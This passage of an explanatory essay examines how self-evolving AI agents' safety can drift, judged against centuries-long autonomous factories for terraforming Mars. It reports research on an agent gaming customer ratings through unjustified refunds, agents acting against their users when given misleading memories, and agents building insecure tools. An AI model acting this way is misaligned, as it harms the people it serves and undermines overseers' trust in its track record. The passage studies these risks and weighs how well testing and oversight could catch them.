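A new workflow that looked harmless generated three answers and tended to choose the most detailed one, which could also be the most dangerous if the request was harmful. Models that trained their own weights also became less safe. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

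Agents that made their own tools often made insecure ones. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on cases designed to invite particular security flaws, and the models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of them on average. These figures have no earlier measurement for comparison, so they show that making tools can be dangerous but not that the agents' behaviour got worse over time.

Memory can also lead an agent to pursue a high score instead of the result the score is meant to measure. In a simulation of 100 rounds, a customer-service agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. An AI running an oxygen factory could change just as abruptly if it remembered getting a high flow-meter reading by recirculating gas, so a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence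 that it was still safe.

Updating the memory or workflow did not change the models' weights. Ellery and Eiben's proposal to keep a factory's weights fixed would therefore not be enough if the factory could still add to its memory or rearrange its procedures. In separate tests by Shao and colleagues, top models with misleading memories often acted against the interests of the people they served, while the same models without memories never did. Memories are easier to undo than changes to weights, because people could erase them if they discovered the problem in time.

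*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that a society of agents can't stay safe while it keeps evolving in complete isolation. The claim applies to closed loops, so it would be alarming for a distant colony of machines that ran as one. But factories could test each update against cases that people wrote before launch, which might provide some of the outside correction that a closed loop lacks. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), safety has to survive both the choice of an update and its later storage and alteration, so a factory would need to repeat the tests after storing the update.

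### Hours compared with centuries

These tests are very short compared with a terraforming project:

| Test or project | Length |
|---|---|
| Saebo and colleagues' coding test | 12 tasks |
| Arike and colleagues' longest test | 74 simulated quarters |
| *3D GameDev Arena* | Hours, with about a thousand model calls |
| *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* | 10 generations of training |
| Freitas's plan for Mars | About 350 years, with up to 34 generations if factories double yearly |

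The 74 quarters represent more than 18 years, but the agent received them only as a long text. The AI-planned rover drives took up only two days. A factory that made one decision an hour during the 330 years of oxygen production would make about 2.9 million decisions, thousands of times as many as the game builders made, and would face events that nobody had simulated.

In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model would complete about half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model runs or how long its values last.

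As with Remote Agent's 3,000 runs on Earth, a clean test record leaves considerable risk in a large population. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs. If the runs were independent, that result is still compatible with a drift rate of about 1.2% per run. At that rate, more than 200 million of Freitas's 18 billion factories would drift.

The experiments most resemble a real project in their number of generations. Ten is already a substantial fraction of 34, and researchers could extend the chain without building a factory. They could also better imitate factories that learn on different parts of Mars by giving each model some independent experience before it trains the next.
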